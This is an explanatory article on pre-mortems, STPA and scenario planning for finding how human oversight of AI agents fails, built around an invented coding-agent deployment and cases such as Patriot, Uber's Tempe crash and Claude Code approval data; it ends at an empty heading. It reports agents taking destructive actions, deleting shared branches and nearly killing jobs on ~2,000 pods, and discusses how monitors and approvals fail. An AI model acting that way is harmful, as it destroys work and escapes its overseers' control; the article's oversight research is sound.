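# Pre-mortems, STPA and Scenario Planning for Finding Failures of Human Oversight Before AI Deployment

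## What are structured scenario methods, and how can their record be judged?

Structured scenario methods are procedures for working out in advance how a plan, a machine or an organisation could fail. A group follows set steps to produce a written list of possible failures and their causes. Engineers in transport, nuclear power and the military have long used these methods, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI. One use is to find, before an AI system is deployed, how the people supervising it could lose control.

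Human oversight is the work of people who watch an AI system, judge what it does, and can correct or stop it. Anyone with such a task is a supervisor, whether a reviewer, an on-call engineer or a manager who sets the rules. Supervisors have lost effective control when they can no longer notice, correct, reverse or stop what the system does in time to prevent serious harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar time limit in its definition. Under that definition, a working stop button does not prove that an engineer has control if the warning arrives too late.

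Failures of oversight are worth looking for before deployment because an agent with access to live systems can do damage that nobody can undo. Oversight can also decay without anyone deciding that it should. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. The agents' code may have improved in the meantime, which would explain some of this, but a test of the model alone would not have revealed the change in the reviewers. Developers also can't calculate the risk from past cases because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, there have been no catastrophic losses of control. They have to imagine how oversight could fail,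 and pre-mortems, STPA and scenario planning are three different ways to do that systematically.

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with the usual critique session, where people say what might go wrong.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from a diagram of who controls what. Analysts then ask how each control action, meaning a command or decision by which a person or machine constrains a process, could be unsafe (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). For example, an overseer could approve a harmful change or halt the agent ten minutes late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing and duration as hard problems, because an AI system can act faster than the people controlling it.

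Scenario planners describe several contrasting ways the outside world might change and test a plan against each, without predicting which will happen. For example, the agent's supplier might replace the model, or the workload might triple while the number of reviewers stays the same. In a tabletop exercise, participants play their own roles as one such crisis unfolds.

### An invented deployment

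The methods are easier to compare when all three have the same system to work on. The one that follows is invented.

A company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands on its own, change the live systems its customers depend on. The agent sends 400 approval requests per eight-hour shift. Two reviewers divide them, which leaves an average of 2.4 minutes per request if neither takes a break. Monitoring reports arrive 30 minutes after an action, by which time the agent has sent another 25 requests. An on-call engineer can halt the agent. A policy team decides which commands need approval and which the agent may run without it.

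All of this is plausible. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a similar arrangement from AI developers' publications, including human approval for commands outside a permitted list and the 30-minute delay, which OpenAI reported for the monitoring of its own coding agents. The volume of requests is also realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the approvals were automatic, since some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Sending the reviewers more requests may therefore make matters worse, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues.

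### Scoring a list of hazards

Suppose a team studies this deployment and lists 20 hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to harm when conditions are bad enough. The length of the list is a poor guide to its quality. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods. STPA yielded the most risks, but its accuracy was only weak to moderate and did not differ significantly from that of the others.

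Recall and precision are better measures. Recall is the share of the real hazards that the team found, and precision is the share of the hazards on its list that were real. If the deployment has 30 real hazards and the team's list of 20 includes 18 of them, recall is 18/30, or 60%, and precision is 18/20, or 90%. A team can raise its recall by writing down everything it can think of, but this lowers precision and makes the list take longer to read. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), students used two versions of a method for finding security threats in software, and on average more than half of each list was wrong (average precision was 0.43 with one version and 0.40 with the other).

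Recall is the harder ratio to obtain because nobody has the full list of real hazards, so researchers often substitute something they can count. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) defines recall as the number of safety requirements found with one method divided by the number found with all the methods in the experiment combined. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it leaves out any requirement that everyone missed, so it overstates the recall of every method.

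Novelty is the share of real findings that the organisation did not already have. If a pre-mortem finds that tired reviewers make mistakes, the hazard is real, but the company already knew about it. Lead time is the interval between a finding and the harm it concerns, and it has to be long enough for a remedy. If the team discovers a month before launch that the halt command would come too late, the company can redesign the monitoring. If the team discovers this on the morning of the launch, the company can only postpone the launch or accept the risk. However good the method, a finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

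Agreement between teams is harder to interpret. If two teams apply one method to the same system and produce different lists, what a company learns depends on which team it hires. Some difference is normal, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would arrive at different hazards. Results also vary when AI models do the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five vendors carried out standard STPA, and the thoroughness of their results varied more than threefold. Yet low agreement can be useful. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020), Salmon observes that front-line staff, managers and regulators produce entirely different analyses because each group knows its own part of the system, and that these differences improve the combined result. In *Testing the validity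 of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode likewise report high validity for one risk assessment method once they pooled the participants' analyses.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A method biologists use to count wild animals can also estimate how many hazards were missed. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then count how many tagged animals appear in a second catch. The hazards found by two teams can serve as the two catches.

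Let team A find 20 hazards in the coding-agent deployment and team B find 15, with 10 on both lists. Team A has found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If A finds two-thirds of hazards in general, then its 20 are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 30. As a formula:

estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / shared hazards = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so on this estimate about five remain undiscovered. A's recall is then 67%, B's is 50%, and their combined recall is 83%.

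The estimate depends on the teams having worked independently. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence to mean that A's finding an item does not change the probability that B finds it. The teams must therefore not confer. If B copied all its entries from A, the overlap would be 15, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 15 = 20, and it would look as though nothing was missing. Hazards that are easy for everyone to spot also raise the overlap and lower the estimate, but to a lesser degree.

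A shared blind spot is worse because the teams can't detect it from their lists. Suppose both teams receive a diagram of the approval queue that leaves out the policy team. Neither will notice that the policy team could exempt a dangerous command from approval. If the omitted part contains ten more hazards, the true total is 40, but the lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same. The teams believe they have found 83% of the hazards when they have found 62.5%.

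False entries instead raise the estimate. Suppose A's 20 hazards are the complete set, and the five that only B listed are mistakes. The formula still gives 30, which is 50% too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the general rule that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision.

The following two applications to real hazard lists show how heavily the estimate depends on the independence assumption. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing for a British defence contract. Halfway through, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of 67.5 against 56 found. By the end they had 40 and 41 with 35 in common, for an estimated total of about 47 against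 46 found. The final figures suggest near-perfect coverage if the teams worked independently, but both used the same user requirements, the same safety standard and similar techniques. Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as grounds for confidence, though they are also good reasons to suspect that the two teams looked in the same places.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on risks in a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. The workshops were held on the same day with different staff and different methods. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other. Based on the overlap, the estimated total was about 190. That was probably too low, because both groups worked from the same breakdown of the clinic's tasks, which covered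 only what the clinic controlled. Earlier investigations of incidents had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but the workshops barely covered it.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

A method's score depends on what its findings are compared with. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) compared methods' findings with several things, including the findings of other methods and accident records. He tested the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through an industrial process and asks what would happen if each part deviated from its design. According to Caseley and colleagues, it scored 89% against other methods and 71% against accident reports. Accidents are the stricter test, which is one reason for ranking the evidence as follows, strongest first.

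1. A prediction confirmed by later events. The team wrote the hazard down, with a date, and then it happened. Nobody could have fitted the list to the answer.
2. A blind test against known incidents. Analysts who have not heard of an incident study the system as it was beforehand, and a judge checks whether they find the causes.
3. A controlled experiment. Comparable groups apply different methods to the same task, which isolates the effect of the method, though often with students, a small system and an answer key that is itself somebody's opinion.
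4. A comparison of lists. Two methods or teams produce different hazards, and it remains unclear which of them are real.
5. Users' opinion. People who took part say that the exercise was worthwhile.

The order applies to work of similar quality. One confirmed prediction picked from a list of two hundred shows that a method can find such a hazard, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, a reader needs the whole list, including the predictions that failed.

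Evaluators should be blind to what happened, because causes look obvious afterwards. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, took 51 incidents from Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing causes four methods would have identified. They put the share at 55% overall, 49% for human causes and only 33% for management and information causes. Even these figures may be too high, since the evaluators had the incident descriptions in front of them. The results are discouraging for oversight, where the causes of failure are largely human and managerial.

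Nine of the ten participants in the clinic study believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. But the incident investigations had found the most serious risks at the boundaries between services, which neither workshop covered.

Confirmed predictions are rare, whatever the quality of the method, because acting on a prediction can prevent the accident that would have confirmed it. Suppose a team finds that the on-call engineer would halt the coding agent half an hour too late, and the company responds by making the agent pause before any irreversible command. A year without an accident would then look the same in the company's records whether or not the hazard had been real. The findings that later events confirm therefore tend to be those that somebody ignored. Near misses can help, as can comparison with a similar site that never adopted the remedy. But Caseley and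 colleagues note that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system is scrapped. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes studies over a system's whole lifetime as so hard to carry out that researchers often compare methods with one another instead.

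## How do people supervising AI systems lose effective control?

A supervisor controls an AI system through a loop of five steps: a signal arrives, the supervisor understands it, the supervisor decides what to do, the supervisor acts, and the action takes effect. In the invented deployment, a request to approve a command appears on a reviewer's screen. The reviewer sees that the command would delete customer data, decides against it and clicks "reject", and the agent does not run the command.

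The loop can break at any step, take too long, or get worse over months. This gives six kinds of failure that a good method should anticipate.

| Kind of failure | Where the loop breaks | Example from the coding-agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | Signal | A rule lets the agent run a destructive command without asking anybody |
| Misjudged signal | Understanding | A reviewer sees the command and takes it for a routine one |
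| Pressure | Decision | A reviewer has doubts but approves because a release is due |
| Missing means or authority | Action and effect | The engineer wants to halt the agent but needs a manager's permission |
| Late response | All the steps together | The engineer halts the agent after it has deleted the data |
| Erosion | The whole loop, over months | The policy team exempts one more command from approval every week |

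A single accident can involve several of these. They also differ in who causes the failure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and active loss of control, in which the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In most of the recorded cases below, people either stopped supervising or kept trying to supervise and could not.

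### The signal never arrives

On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and many of the dead were children. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and US analysts noticed the change in 2019. But they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US officials cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). If that is right, analysts had recorded the warning years before the strike, but it never reached the people who needed it.

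The same officials say excessive reliance on AI was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the operation, used Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. If so, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without checking enough.

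A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, because the staff may have relied on a check that Palantir never agreed to provide. The causes remain disputed. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and EconoTimes described the role of AI as unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have lacked the information needed to make it well.

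Supervisors of software agents sometimes switch off the prompts that ask for their approval. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them, but users can write rules that exempt some commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 about 5% of active users of the command-line version had exempted every shell command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. An exemption for Python, for example, looks narrow but lets the agent do almost anything a Python program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions that month started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. Many of these users may work where little can go wrong. In the invented deployment, though, one broad exemption would hide most of the agent's dangerous commands from both reviewers.

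Agents have already done damage by misreading what a user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and ran a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The description doesn't make clear whether anybody saw the command before it ran, so a supervisor may have had no warning or may have misjudged it.

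A near miss at the same company could have done much more damage. Anthropic reports that during a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the agent before any person did.

### The supervisor misjudges the signal

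A reviewer who has seen 500 harmless requests reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too. That expectation is nearly always correct, which makes it hard to keep reading carefully. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigator NTSB reviewed studies of this problem going back to 1982, covering simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People monitoring a machine detect its failures less well when it seldom fails, so making the machine more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain.

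The most direct recent measurement comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with an AI agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each reviewer in the invented deployment handles 200 requests per shift and would pass the fiftieth after two hours.

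These percentages may not apply directly to a professional review team. The testers had nothing at stake, which probably made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The drop over a session looks like fatigue, although people who get through more than 50 prompts may also be the ones who read least. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default in its product. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company would need its own evidence before counting on its reviewers to do much better.

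The automatic classifier that Anthropic proposed as a replacement blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands it let through, which would have raised the total to 943. But Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The invented agent makes such changes, but most of the testers were less careful than this advice requires.

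Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan gives them more to object to, but the higher rejection rate is also consistent with people reading more carefully when a tool asks them less often and about something that plainly matters.

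Rare errors can mislead a crew in another way, as happened with the US Army's Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the software classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly.

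Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that period, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. Shooting at two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, and an operator could reasonably call such a system reliable. But Patriot fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those were against friendly aircraft:

wrong engagements / all engagements = 2 / 11 = 18%

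An operator who has learned that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can be right about that and still be badly wrong about the track now on the screen. Similarly, someone supervising a coding agent whose requests are nearly always safe can still misjudge the current request.

### The response comes too late

A supervisor can get every step right and still fail if the steps take too long. Control requires that

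time to signal + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber, driving itself, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

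- 5.6 seconds before impact, the software detected the woman. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over.
- About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.
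- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer.

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough. But by the time the software recognised the emergency, no human reaction could have stopped the car before it reached her. Uber's plan relied on the operator to cover the software's mistakes, so it could work only if the operator recognised the danger before the software did.

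Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. The braking system needed no action from the operator, and in simulations the manufacturer ran afterwards, assuming perfect sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented deployment. Suppose the on-call engineer needs five minutes to read a monitoring report, five to decide and one to halt the agent. With the 30-minute reporting delay, 41 minutes pass between the harmful action and the halt, during which the agent sends about 34 more requests. If the damage becomes permanent after 20 minutes, the company has to shorten the delay or make the agent wait before it acts. Training the engineer to read faster will not help, because the reporting delay alone is longer than 20 minutes.

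Usage data suggest that a half-hour delay is long for current agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A report that arrives 30 minutes later will nearly always describe finished work, though it may still help people repair any damage. The longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, so in a few cases a report could arrive while the agent was still working.

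### The supervisor lacks the means or authority to act

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check the system's decisions before it fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could track targets but not fire at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened next. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of its operators after the war.

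Radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile homed in on an F/A-18 instead of the nonexistent ballistic missile.

This officer was paying attention, and nobody doubted his authority to give the order. But the control he used did not do what he thought it did, either because he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or because he forgot under stress. According to Hawley, automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The standby arrangement, adopted as a remedy for the first accident, contributed to the second, so a team that adds a safeguard should analyse the system again with the safeguard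 in it.

The next remedy had a similar weakness. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask for permission. The rule made a unit less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it also meant the unit might respond too late to a real missile.

With AI agents, it may be unclear who has the authority to intervene. Carlucci and colleagues looked for who holds each power in the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers and in related regulation. They found a named holder for the power to expand an AI system's deployment, but none for the power to pause, restrict or reroute it. Developers may well have settled this internally without publishing it. The invented company could have the same gap. Its on-call engineer has a halt command, but perhaps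 no written right to use it at three in the morning if halting the agent would stop work for every customer.

### Pressure overrides the supervisor

A supervisor may understand that an action is dangerous but still approve it because refusing has a downside. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other kinds of failure, partly because company logs record an approval given under pressure the same way as one given in full agreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* is useful because it reports software practitioners admitting that they skipped review when short of time, which the log alone would not have shown.

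When faster approval brings visible gains, reviewers can come under pressure to speed up even if nobody intends to weaken oversight. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. Automatic approval may not have caused the difference, since enthusiastic users may be more likely to choose it. But a manager who sees the figure has a reason to ask why the reviewers are so slow, and nobody has a comparable figure for the accidents that slow reviewers prevented.

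In the Patriot units, the pressure came from training and from what Hawley calls the command climate. He argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the "ready" order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley regards this as a judgment made in hindsight. If an organisation teaches people to trust a machine and then punishes them for trusting it, the next crew learns little about when to intervene.

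People who set the rules face pressure too. In 1992, after Patriot's apparent success in the first Gulf War, Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of automated command and control. He urged Patriot's developers to be cautious about automatic mode, but by his account he "got nowhere", and the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. After the 2003 incidents, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

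This is close to the strongest kind of evidence, a written prediction that later events confirmed, but we have only Hawley's account of it. He made the prediction by combining research on automation with what he knew of the system, and he did not need a pre-mortem, STPA or a scenario exercise. A fair test of those methods should therefore measure how much they add to what an informed person can predict from existing research.

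### Oversight erodes through routine

The operator in Tempe had stopped concentrating well before the last six seconds. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She had completed this test route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

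Uber's supervision had weakened as well. About five months before the crash, the company went from two operators per car to one because a new tablet had made it easier to record events during a drive. This removed the person most likely to notice that the remaining operator was watching television. Cameras in the cars filmed the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and the company's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

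Users of coding agents also loosen their supervision with experience. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People also exercised less control over harder work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Part of the difference is because approving every step of a long task is impractical, but mistakes are also hardest to spot in long tasks.

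Anthropic draws a more hopeful conclusion, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In its view, they have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it may be the better method for many tasks. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users missed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can diligently interrupt for these reasons and still overlook a command that deletes a database.

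A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous, because a better agent needs less correction. Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rising approval rate that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers is ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish a better agent from a worse supervisor, a company has to know how many bad requests were approved, which it can't learn from its approval log.

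Rules can drift in the same gradual way. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with an exemption for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Carlucci and colleagues observe that code review, the only later check in the arrangement they studied, evaluates one change at a time, so nobody receives feedback on the combined effect of many small rule changes. If the invented policy team exempts one harmless-looking command per week, after a year the reviewers will no longer see 52 kinds of command. Some of those may be dangerous only in combination, and no single exemption will look like a mistake.

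When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. Its old cameras had recorded operators looking away from the road before the crash, and it installed a new camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor whenever the operator looks away for several seconds.

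## Does imagining failure in a pre-mortem reveal more hazards?

A pre-mortem is meant to identify needed safeguards before an accident, such as the second operator that Uber put back only after the crash.

A pre-mortem probably reveals more possible hazards than ordinary brainstorming. In most experiments, people who imagine a failure list more or better reasons for it than people who use another method, but it is much less clear how many of those reasons are real. In the best-described successes, somebody in the room already knew about the problem and had not mentioned it. This makes the method promising for oversight, since reviewers and on-call engineers often know things that their managers don't. It is less likely to reveal a hazard that nobody present knows anything about.

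### How to run one, and why it might work

Klein set out the procedure in 2007, and the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex, adopted it soon afterwards. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, adds practical detail from the site.

1. The project manager briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. At Savannah River the facilitator describes a failure so bad that former teammates avoid eye contact in the street.
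3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence. Klein allows a few minutes for this and Savannah River up to 20.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until nobody has a new one. A first speaker who read out a whole list might leave the others with nothing to add.
5. The team ranks the reasons. Klein's article has no such step, but at Savannah River each member can get three sticky notes to put on the three most worrying risks.
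6. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. At Savannah River the whole team first works out a response to each risk.

A pre-mortem uses what psychologists call prospective hindsight, which means imagining a future event as if it had already happened. There are two explanations of why this should work better than asking "what could go wrong?". The first is that people who are told a plan has failed have to explain why, while people who are told only that it might fail can reply that it probably won't and stop thinking.

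The other explanation is that the exercise makes dissent acceptable. Someone who criticises a plan at a kickoff meeting risks looking disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked everybody for criticism. McDermott describes how Klein demonstrated the problem at a conference class in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody had any. He then asked who had silently questioned it, and hands went up. McDermott had noticed oddities too but assumed that Klein had a reason for them. A reviewer who thinks 400 requests per shift is too many could easily assume that the manager has a reason for that number.

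Klein's own examples fit the second explanation better, because in both of them someone voiced a problem that did not have to be discovered. In one, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other, an executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review.

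### What the "30%" measured

Klein wrote that a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and most advice on pre-mortems includes this figure. If that were right, it would be excellent evidence, because researchers can only count a reason as correct if they know what really caused the outcome.

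Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined an event as having certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons in this experiment but did not assess their quality, so the result does not show that people identified reasons more correctly or that imagining failure reveals more hazards.

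The mistake has still spread. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which recommends pre-mortems to people building machine-learning systems, repeats the claim, including the word "correctly". EFCOG changes it to an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons are real hazards, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the method. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons, six of them real. With 30% more, it lists 13. If the extra three are as likely to be real as the first ten, the team has found about eight real hazards. If none of the three is real, it still has six, and the share that are real has fallen from 60% to 46%.

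These summaries also don't show which part of the instruction produced the extra reasons. Klein mentions only that the event has "already occurred", while Collins adds "with certainty". These are different conditions, since a team could assume that its plan is certain to fail next year. The distinction hardly matters to someone running a session, because announcing that the plan has failed makes the failure both past and certain, but it matters more to anyone who wants to shorten or adapt the method.

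A later study at Michigan Technological University offers indirect evidence. It compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case exercise, which also directs attention to failure but does not declare that the failure has happened. When 72 people evaluated their groups' plans for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or solutions they produced. When 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Declaring the failure certain may therefore help most when people don't know the plan well. The two methods also produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, which supports using more than one prompt.

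### Confidence falls, but is the list better?

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem on 178 university students, who evaluated a plan for responding to H1N1 flu. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) gives the five conditions as a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique and a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. The researchers attributed this to participants treating the failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

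Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, then asked whether imagining any definite outcome would have the same effect. Their 53 students evaluated a university's plan for a security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual pre-mortems had statistically indistinguishable effects on confidence. With so few students, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that a company can get at least this effect without a meeting.

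Lower confidence is an improvement only if the team was overconfident, and it doesn't show which hazards are real. In the flu experiment, after the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. This should slightly worry a safety team, because unless the solutions were good, the exercise reassured the students about a plan that still had faults.

Two experiments come closer to testing whether pre-mortems reveal more hazards. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa studied 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds* (2009). Dickinson reports that the auditors who used a pre-mortem identified more fraud risks, and of higher quality, than those who brainstormed.

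The other, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop and two colleagues, 2016), is the best experiment on pre-mortems so far. It compared the method with brainstorming. Collins describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which detonates near the target, to a torpedo that had previously had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty members scored the risks without knowing which technique a team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

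The plan came from a real case in which the planners had missed some serious risks, so the panel could also check whether the teams found those risks. The pre-mortem teams found them more often. They also produced significantly more good risks and more effective changes to the plan. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the real case had already shown what some of the serious risks were.

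The experiment still has limitations. People in a team influence one another, so the sample is better counted as between 17 and 25 teams than as 101 people. The teams considered only one plan, which concerned a weapon rather than people supervising a machine. It is also unclear what caused the improvement over brainstorming. A pre-mortem includes a period of silent writing, and Keysor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who brainstorm in groups come up with fewer unique ideas than people who brainstorm alone. If the brainstorming teams started talking straight away, some of the pre-mortem's advantage may have come from the silent writing rather than from imagining failure. A company might then get much of the improvement by having people write before they talk.

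There is less evidence that pre-mortems change what happens afterwards. At Michigan Technological University, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, half of them with a pre-mortem and half with the military's standard way of evaluating a plan. Teams committed fewer fouls when they used the pre-mortem, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. This result is encouraging because it measures mistakes in the task itself. But the cadets carried out their plans immediately, whereas the people overseeing an AI system may have to remember a warning for months.

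### What happened when organisations used it

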